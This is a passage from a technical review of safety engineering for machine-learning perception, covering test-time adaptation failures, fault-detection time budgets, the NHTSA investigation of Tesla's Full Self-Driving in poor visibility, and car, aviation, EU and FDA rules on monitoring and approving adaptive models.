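Methods that lower entropy can reinforce a network's errors. If a fault causes the network to classify a worn bearing as sound with 70% confidence, the next gradient step raises that confidence. On their most severe corruption, Eastwood and colleagues tried pseudo-labelling, a related method that trains a network on its own most likely answers. The network was right 2.7% of the time, with an average confidence close to 100%. Even when accuracy improves, confidence can become less reliable. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT raised accuracy from 36.4%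 to 66.0%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 19.4 to 25.7 points. Refreshing alone reduced the gap to 12.5 points. A monitor that rejects predictions with low softmax confidence would therefore accept more of the errors after TENT adapts the network.

Such errors can build up until the model stops working. In Sreeram and colleagues' tests on a stream of about 50,000 foggy pictures, a vision transformer classified 65.7% correctly without adaptation and 2.4% with TENT. A device that processes three pictures a second would receive that many in less than five hours. The researchers reset the network before each new corruption, whereas a device in the field might run for months.

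Stopping the adaptation early is also unsafe. When Sreeram and colleagues limited the total extra computation to one second, TENT adapted to 18 batches and then stopped. The frozen network's accuracy was 0.1%, equal to guessing among 1,000 classes. TENT had discarded the training means and variances, and 18 batches were not enough to replace them. SHOT-IM, a simpler version of SHOT that keeps the training values, scored 32.2% after it stopped.

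### A fault hidden from its monitor

Adaptation can also prevent the device from reporting a fault. In an example from Rehan and colleagues, Gaussian noise had moved one channel 1.8 standard deviations from its normal mean, and FORGE reduced the distance to 0.06. A monitor that compares this channel's mean with the training data would detect the fault if it read the values before the correction, but would measure almost no difference if it read them afterwards.

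The model's answers may still be poor, as the 60.3% accuracy with Gaussian noise shows. The user would then have no warning that the camera is damaged and the model is much less accurate. If the damage gets worse, the correction grows with it until the lost information can no longer be replaced, and accuracy drops without an earlier alarm.

The remedy requires almost no extra computation, because FORGE already calculates what the monitor needs. In the worked example, the channel's displacement is (1.1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.8 standard deviations. The device can raise an alarm when this number exceeds a limit, even while the correction is active. Monitors that read later layers would have to run on an occasional prediction made without the correction, because those layers otherwise receive corrected values.

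### Safeguards

The most basic safeguard is a frozen copy of the original model. With FORGE, this takes no extra storage because the weights never change and the program can skip the correction. With TENT, the device must store the original γ and β as well as the training means and variances. The copy also preserves the version the manufacturer tested, which matters for products that need approval.

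A frozen copy helps only if the device can decide when to use it. Rehan and colleagues run the network with and without the correction on the first few batches of a stream, then keep whichever version is more confident on average. This roughly doubles the computation for those batches. On CIFAR-10-C, the check kept adaptation for 12 of the 15 corruptions and rejected it in both cases where it did harm. With more classes, the check rejected adaptation too often. On CIFAR-100-C, it reduced the average gain from 14.4 to 5.9 points. On a 200-class dataset, it rejected adaptation every time and lost the entire 11-point gain, because the unadapted network was overconfident in its errors.

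The check also depends on detecting when a new stream begins, which is clear in a benchmark but not for a device on a lamp post. Using the same check with TENT would be risky because confidence can rise for wrong answers too.

Other methods limit how much the model can change. Dong and colleagues blend each picture's means and variances with the training values, and give the training values more weight when the difference is large. As a result, the most severe faults get the least correction. The researchers also reset the network after every picture, so errors cannot build up. The method needs no batches, and it raised accuracy on suddenly changing corruptions slightly, from 76.3% to 79.1%.

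NOTE, a method by Gong and colleagues, instead adjusts a channel's mean only when a picture's own mean differs from the stored one by more than four times the expected random variation. If the stored mean is 10, the standard deviation is 2 and the channel has 100 values, that limit is 4 · 2/√100 = 0.8. A picture with a mean of 10.5 causes no adjustment, and one with a mean of 12 moves the channel's mean to 12 − 0.8 = 11.2. NOTE also keeps a memory of 64 inputs, balanced over the predicted classes and over time, and adapts to those instead of the latest batch. This explains its good results on realistic streams, but it needs gradients and a network trained with the modified normalization, so it would not run on a folded 8-bit model.

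Resets can also be less frequent. SAR, a relative of TENT, returns to the original model when its predictions become suspiciously confident, and it ignores inputs with very uncertain predictions. In the fog test where TENT failed, SAR scored 67.2%, slightly better than no adaptation. If the fault is permanent, however, each reset discards a useful correction. With FORGE, the device would need another 440 pictures to recover half of that correction. After someone cleans the lens, FORGE keeps applying the old correction until its running values return to normal, turning a correct value of 0.2 into −0.36. A device should therefore reset after maintenance.

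None of these safeguards establishes whether the sensor or the world has changed, so the device needs to diagnose the change before it adapts. It could keep updating FORGE's running values without applying the correction, and investigate when the displacement is large. A second sensor, a physical limit or a stored test picture might then show where the change came from. If the cause is a known offset or gain in the sensor, correcting the reading is simpler than adapting the model and helps every program that uses the reading. Adaptation is more useful for reversible faults that are hard to describe with one formula, such as a slightly defocused lens. Rehan and colleagues' check relies on confidence instead of a diagnosis, so diagnosing before adapting still needs testing.

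A device with a single sensor often cannot distinguish a sensor fault from a change in the world. Adapting the model then assumes that the world has stayed the same. That may be reasonable for a camera that counts birds, where a mistake does little harm, but it is a bad assumption for a bearing monitor or a smoke alarm, whose purpose is to report changes in the world.

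## Responding in time, and what safety rules require

A system that can neither correct a sensor fault nor rule one out has to respond in another way. It can warn someone, slow down, switch to a backup or stop, but the response must take effect before the fault causes harm:

t_detect + t_decide + t_act ≤ t_hazard

Here t_hazard is the time from the start of the fault to when it could first cause an accident. The other terms are the times the system needs to notice the fault, choose a response and carry it out.

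### The time budget

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a closed part of an airport. A camera on the aircraft films the way ahead, and a neural network searches the footage for No Entry signs up to 85 m away. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by at most 6 m/s².

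An aircraft at speed v with deceleration a needs v²/(2a) to stop, which is 20 m here. It covers another 46 m while the pilot reacts. That leaves 19 m of the 85, or 1.2 seconds, for the system to recognise the sign and sound the alert. The budget is very sensitive to the other figures:

| Situation | Distance during reaction | Braking distance | Time left for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 knots, pilot brakes | 46 m | 20 m | 1.2 s |
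| 30 knots, automatic braking | 0 m | 20 m | 4.2 s |
| 20 knots, pilot brakes | 31 m | 9 m | 4.4 s |
| 30 knots, pilot brakes at half the deceleration | 46 m | 40 m | None, since the aircraft needs 86 m |

The system bases each decision on 12 images, so it has to process about ten a second to finish in 1.2 seconds. If the camera fails just as the sign comes into view, a monitor has to detect the failure within the same 1.2 seconds. The CUSUM alarm that took 3.5 seconds in a car would come too late.

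A fault that began at the gate is much easier to handle, because the aircraft can test its camera for minutes before it moves. Designers can therefore run slow, thorough checks at start-up and only fast ones during operation, but the start-up checks will not catch a fault that begins later, such as a lens that fogs over on the taxiway.

### Fallbacks and when they are unavailable

| Fallback | When it helps | When it is unavailable |
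|---|---|---|
| Restart a component | A driver or program has hung. | The damage is physical, or the system cannot do without the data during the restart. |
| Switch to a simpler backup | Another sensor or a fixed rule can do a basic version of the task. | The backup shares the faulty sensor, its power supply or its blind spot. |
| Reduce speed or function | The danger grows with speed or with the range of tasks. | The system cannot slow down enough, as with an aircraft close to its stalling speed. |
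| Hand over to a person | Someone is present, alert and able to do the task. | Nobody is watching, or the warning leaves too little time. |
| Stop safely | Standing still is safer than going on. | The system is in flight, on a level crossing or keeping a patient alive. |

UN Regulation 157 covers lane-keeping systems that allow the driver to look away from the road. After such a system signals the driver to take over, it must keep driving and, unless there is a severe failure, wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. At 30 m/s, the car travels 300 m in that time. If its only forward-facing sensor stops providing usable data, the car can't drive that distance safely, so it needs a second source of information even to hand over control properly.

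A small device has fewer and often simpler options. A bearing monitor with a suspect accelerometer can report "no valid reading" instead of "normal" and leave the decision to a technician. It should not necessarily stop the pump, since a cooling pump that stops without warning may do more damage than a worn bearing. A glucose monitor can hide its reading and prompt the user to do a blood test, but this works only if the user is awake and has a meter.

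### Restarts and reconfiguration in SUNSET

Knowing which component to restart is harder than writing a restart into the design. *SUNSET* (Wiedholz, Paintner and colleagues, 2026) provides a testbed for this problem. It replays simulated drone flights through a chain of programs. Two programs supply colour and depth images respectively, a third matches the images by time stamp, and a neural network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or building. A separate controller monitors the chain and can change it.

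The testbed can inject 11 faults, but the controller detects only five kinds of symptom. Six faults stop output from the camera, the matching program or the network. For example, a loose cable and a hung driver both stop the camera's output. Four others lower the network's confidence in its answers: shifted colours, noisy depth pictures, misaligned pictures, and an image-enhancement step mistakenly applied to good pictures. The last fault blurs the picture.

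A controller can respond by changing a setting, connecting a program to a different data stream or restarting a program. It can also end and relaunch the program's process, which simulates a hardware restart. The testbed includes separate networks for colour alone, depth alone and both together, so a controller could keep operating with one camera.

Wiedholz and colleagues tested a simple controller. It relaunches any program that stops sending output, and it recalibrates the matching step whenever the network's average entropy exceeds 0.06. They did three 20-second runs on each of 54 fault combinations, each containing one outage and two milder faults.

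| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to notice a symptom and choose a response | 1.44 s |
| Time without regular output, per run | 6.52 s |
| Unnecessary relaunches, per run | 2.0 |
| Overlap with the correct labels, no faults | 0.47 |
| Overlap, milder faults and no controller | 0.28 |
| Overlap, all faults with the controller | 0.30 |

The first row corresponds to t_detect + t_decide, which alone exceeds the aircraft's 1.2 seconds. Carrying out the response took most of the remaining time. The drone had no regular output for a third of each run, and at 10 m/s it would have flown 65 m in those 6.5 seconds. The downtime depends on an artificial delay the researchers built into each relaunch, so it does not predict the delay on a real drone.

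The controller hardly improved label quality, mainly because it can't correct three of the four faults that make the network uncertain. Its only remedy for uncertainty is recalibration, which doesn't fix shifted colours. It also relaunched programs when a quicker restart would have been enough. Trying the quick restart first would save time in those cases but add a delay when a relaunch is needed, so the better order depends on which faults are common and how long the system can wait.

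### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when the system cannot handle the conditions. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is investigating whether FSD warns drivers early enough in poor visibility.

In mid-2021 Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the company then developed a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver. The driver needs this warning as much when glare or fog limits a working camera as when the camera is faulty.

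NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had counted nine, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One, in November 2023, killed a person, and another caused an injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of more such crashes from Tesla's replies, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

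Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which suggests it would have made no difference to the other six.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's opening document for that stage (2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and adds six recent incidents for examination. The two documents mix observations with suspicions, which have different weight:

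| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| In the crashes reviewed, alerts were absent or came just before impact. | NHTSA's observation from incident data |
| The update might have affected three of nine crashes. | Tesla's analysis, as reported by NHTSA |
| Gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes. | NHTSA's belief, based on Tesla's description of its records |
| The system fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly. | A concern, and the "alleged defect" under investigation |
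| Radar would have prevented the crashes. | Not established |

Nine crashes also do not give a crash rate without the distance the cars drove with FSD in fog, dust and glare. Judging that rate would require a comparison with human drivers in the same conditions.

#### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that conflicting sensor readings confuse the system, and that this ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on one type of sensor. 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina, summarises his argument. It adds that Tesla fitted its own high-precision radar to some Model S and Model X cars, then dropped it on the grounds that radar lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio.

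Tesla also maintains that software can overcome the cameras' weakness. In an April 2025 earnings call, it said its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance in glare. It has made stronger claims in public posts, one of which reads "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

The tests with late camera images give some support to the argument about contradictions. Without radar, however, the car's monitor has to judge visibility from the same images that have lost the detail. Musk may have seen some merit in radar. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relies on the news site Electrek, reports a private message in which he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He said at the time that no radar was good enough.

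#### The questions of July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. One of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), amounts to a request for Tesla's time budget. For every kind of poor visibility that makes FSD disengage, Tesla has to state four intervals:

- from the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
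- from first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until the system disengages

Suppose a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle, the driver needs 2 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s². The car covers 60 m during the reaction and 75 m while braking, so the driver needs an alert at least 135 m, or 4.5 seconds, before the obstacle. If dust hides everything beyond 100 m, an alert triggered by detecting the obstacle comes too late, even if detection is instant. At 89 km/h or less, the driver could still stop within 100 m. If detection takes a second, that maximum speed falls to 76 km/h.

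NHTSA also asked which tests supported Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. Tesla must also supply the detection system's counts of true and false positives and negatives, and explain what it sacrificed when it reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility. A more sensitive monitor would warn earlier but would also slow the car unnecessarily more often. NHTSA had examined unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas in a separate case. It closed that case on the day it sent the letter, because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

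The request that attracted the most attention concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had supplied in answer to earlier questions that NHTSA (2024) sent on 5 November 2024. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asked for the related messages, test records and safety assessments. The document's title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar. Because the letter does not quote the document, it is unclear in which situations radar was thought to help, how large the benefit was or whether the company accepted the conclusion.

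Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". The deadline for the questions about alert timing did not change. The Sina article, dated 5 December 2026, discusses the investigation without mentioning a recall or a closure. This is weak evidence that neither had happened, but it is consistent with the official documents, none of which contains a finding that FSD has a safety defect.

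### What the car standards require

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning electronics in cars, requires the fault-handling time interval to fit within the fault-tolerant time interval. The fault-handling time interval is the time the system takes to detect a fault and reach a safe state, or at least a temporary emergency mode. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The standard sets no universal limit, so the manufacturer has to derive one for each hazard. The limit will be much shorter for unwanted steering than for a faulty parking sensor.

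The standard also asks how many faults the safety mechanisms catch. Diagnostic coverage is the share of a component's failure rate that they detect or control:

coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

An annex gives typical values for the coverage of different sensor checks, meaning the share of dangerous failures they detect: low (60%) for a valid-range check, medium (90%) for a plausibility check and high (99%) for a comparison with a correlated sensor. If a camera develops 200 dangerous hardware failures per billion hours, the three checks would leave 80, 20 and 2 of them undetected, respectively. For the most serious hazards, at automotive safety integrity level D, the standard's target for the whole function is fewer than 10 per billion hours, so only the comparison would leave room for failures in the other components.

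These percentages apply to random hardware failures, not to cases where a system with a working camera and processor misclassifies a lorry as sky. Even a thorough check does not count towards them if it finds the fault only after the hazard has developed.

ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to look for conditions that can trigger hazardous behaviour, such as low sun, estimate the harm they could do, and change the design or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. It is hard to show that few unknown triggering conditions remain. If test cars drive N hours without a hazardous event, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N per hour. Showing that the rate is below one event per 100,000 hours therefore takes 300,000 uneventful hours, or just over a year for 100 cars that each drive eight hours a day. If dense fog makes up 1% of that time, only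 3,000 of those hours provide evidence about fog.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to machine learning. It covers deriving safety requirements for a model, choosing training and test data, analyzing safety, and monitoring after the car is on the road. It calls for an assurance argument from the manufacturer, a structured case that the evidence supports each safety claim. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members. The manufacturer chooses the monitor and the acceptable error rate.

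### Aviation guidance and the EU AI Act

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes monitoring an explicit objective in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It asks developers to check during operation that inputs stay within the stated operating conditions, in both range and distribution, and that outputs stay within the expected performance. The system should inform its users of any deviation. Checking the distribution requires something like an OOD monitor, with false alarms like those seen on the runway detector. The concept paper is guidance, not law. EASA published a first proposal for formal specifications in November 2025.

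Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, but much less specific. High-risk AI systems must maintain appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The Act mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. It sets no detection rate or time limit and leaves such details to technical standards.

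Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft because they come under their own EU safety laws. The Act only requires the Commission to take its requirements into account when adding rules on AI to those laws. The Act covers medical devices more directly. A program that doses insulin and needs outside approval as a medical device also counts as a high-risk AI system.

The start dates for these duties have moved. They were originally 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 Parliament and the Council both backed 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

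### From a hazard rate to a requirement on the model

Neither the car standards nor the aviation guidance specifies how many images a network may misread. Pai derives a limit for the taxiing aircraft. A missing or wrong alert counts as a "minor" failure, because the pilot is still looking out of the window. Aviation rules allow one such failure per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment divided this allowance among the system's parts, giving the sign detector 4 missed warnings per 10,000 flights. With an average of two signs per flight, the limit is 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.

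The detector confirms a sign if it finds it in at least 6 of 12 images, so it fails when it misses 7 or more. If it misses each image independently with probability p, the probability of failure is

q = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Pai finds that q reaches the limit when p is 12.4%, and sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. The formula also shows what a camera fault would do:

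| Images missed | Signs missed, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 |
| 12.4% | 2 |
| 20% | 39 |
| 30% | 386 |
| 50% | 3,872 |

A requirement as low as 90% correct images is possible for an aircraft only because the system is a second line of defence and has 12 attempts. If a missed sign were catastrophic, with a limit of one in a billion, the same formula would allow misses in only about 2% of images.

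The figures assume that misses are independent, but misses in successive images of the same sign are correlated. In the extreme case, the network either finds the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. A detector that misses 10% of images would then miss 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai accepts that the images are correlated but defends the formula as a way to set a requirement. To show that a finished detector meets the limit, the developer has to test it on real sequences. Even checking the miss rate for single images takes a lot of data. By a standard statistical bound, about 26,400 independent images are enough to estimate it to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error.

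Pai also assumes that the camera is working, calibrated and firmly mounted. Dropping that assumption gives a requirement for the monitor as well. Let f be the share of taxi operations in which the camera is faulty, q₀ and q₁ the probabilities of missing a sign without and with the fault, and c the share of faults that the monitor reports in time. If the crew stop relying on the system after a report, the probability of an unexpected miss is

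q = (1 − f) · q₀ + f · (1 − c) · q₁

With q₀ at 0.5 in 10,000 and the limit at 2 in 10,000, the monitor needs the following coverage:

| Fault | How often it is present | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt that raises misses to 30% of images | 1 in 100 taxi operations | 61% |
| A blind camera | 1 in 100 | 98.5% |
| A blind camera | 1 in 1,000 | 85% |

A rare or mild fault therefore needs a much less capable monitor than a frequent and severe fault does. The most uncertain number in this calculation is usually f, because few operators record how often their cameras are dirty.

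### SafeML in a probabilistic safety argument

The calculation above uses one average for all flights, but a system can also update its risk estimate while it runs. Arshadizadeh and colleagues do this for a platoon, a line of self-driving vehicles that closely follow a human-driven leader. Each follower reads speed-limit signs with a neural network, and SafeML compares the picture with the training data and labels it familiar or unfamiliar.

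Both results go into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows are dependences with known probabilities. Other nodes represent the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the agreement between the leader's and follower's distance sensors. The network combines all of these into one of six states. The vehicle drives normally in the best state, takes more care or slows down in the middle ones, and brakes hard in the fifth. In the sixth, the sign reader is unreliable, so the vehicle falls back on basic adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance without reading signs.

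A small example shows the principle. Suppose the network misreads 2% of signs, and SafeML flags 80% of the misread pictures and 5% of the others. After a flag, the probability of a misreading is

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 25%

The probability that a sign has been misread is 25% with a flag and 0.4% without one. Suppose a misread sign is dangerous only when the distance measurement is also unreliable, which happens independently 10% of the time. The risk is then 2.5% with the flag and 0.04% without it, so a vehicle with a risk limit of 1% would switch to the fallback only when the flag is raised. If the distance sensor were unreliable just 1% of the time, the risk with the flag would be 0.25%, and the vehicle could continue without the fallback.

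This is more flexible than a monitor that stops the vehicle at every alarm, and it records which piece of evidence led to the decision. However, the result depends on the probabilities in the network. Turning SafeML's result into the chance of a misreading requires testing the sign reader on labelled unfamiliar pictures. The independence assumption can also fail, since heavy rain may affect both the sign reader and the distance sensor. Arshadizadeh and colleagues also switch to the fallback whenever SafeML's p-value is below 0.01, regardless of the other evidence.

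### Approving a model that changes

Pai's argument assumes that the model stays the same after training. Such a model always gives the same answer to the same picture, so tests before approval remain evidence of how it behaves afterwards. A model that adapts on the device does not have this property. If adaptation raised the share of missed images from 10% to 20%, the aircraft would miss signs at about 20 times the permitted rate, and the approval tests would not reveal it. A drifting sensor can also raise the miss rate, so freezing the model solves only part of the problem. EASA's concept paper assumes that developers train a model before approval and then freeze it, and leaves learning in operation for later.

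The cautious option is to keep the model fixed and change only the sensor calibration, within limits. If the software may correct a thermometer by at most 2 °C, the developer can test the model across the full range of corrections before approval. If the sensor needs a larger correction, the software requests maintenance. This approach works only for simple faults, such as an offset or gain error.

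Another option is runtime assurance, which allows a complex or changing component to operate as long as a simple, thoroughly tested monitor can override it. If the adaptive model's output falls outside safe limits, a fixed backup takes over. Approval then depends mainly on the monitor and the backup. This suits a controller whose safe limits are easy to state, such as a maximum speed, but it suits a tumour detector less well, because a monitor that could detect every wrong diagnosis would itself be a better detector than the one it was checking.

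US law lets medical device manufacturers obtain approval for changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress created the legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices two years later. The plan describes the planned changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan may need one. The guidance allows automatic updates and changes that differ between sites, as long as the plan describes them.

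The EU AI Act has a similar provision. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but a change to a learning system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider defined it in advance and the first assessment covered it. Article 15 also requires providers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. For example, a classifier might retrain itself on its own wrong answers.

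Such plans fit retraining at the manufacturer better than adaptation on an isolated device, because the protocol requires the changed model to pass a test. A manufacturer can collect new labelled pictures, retrain the model and reject the new version if its accuracy falls. A camera on a lamp post has no new labels. It could store a labelled test set, but those pictures were taken through a clean lens. A model that has adapted correctly to a dirty lens may do worse on them, while one that has not adapted would pass.

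A device that receives occasional reference measurements has a better chance. Suppose a plan lets a glucose monitor recalibrate itself if no more than 5% of its readings are seriously wrong afterwards. To show this with 95% confidence, the device would need 59 independent comparisons with a blood meter, all without a serious error. A user who takes two blood tests a day would need a month to collect them, but the sensor lasts only about two weeks. The manufacturer could pool results from many users to support the recalibration method in general, but this would not show that a particular sensor, perhaps from a faulty production line, is reading correctly.
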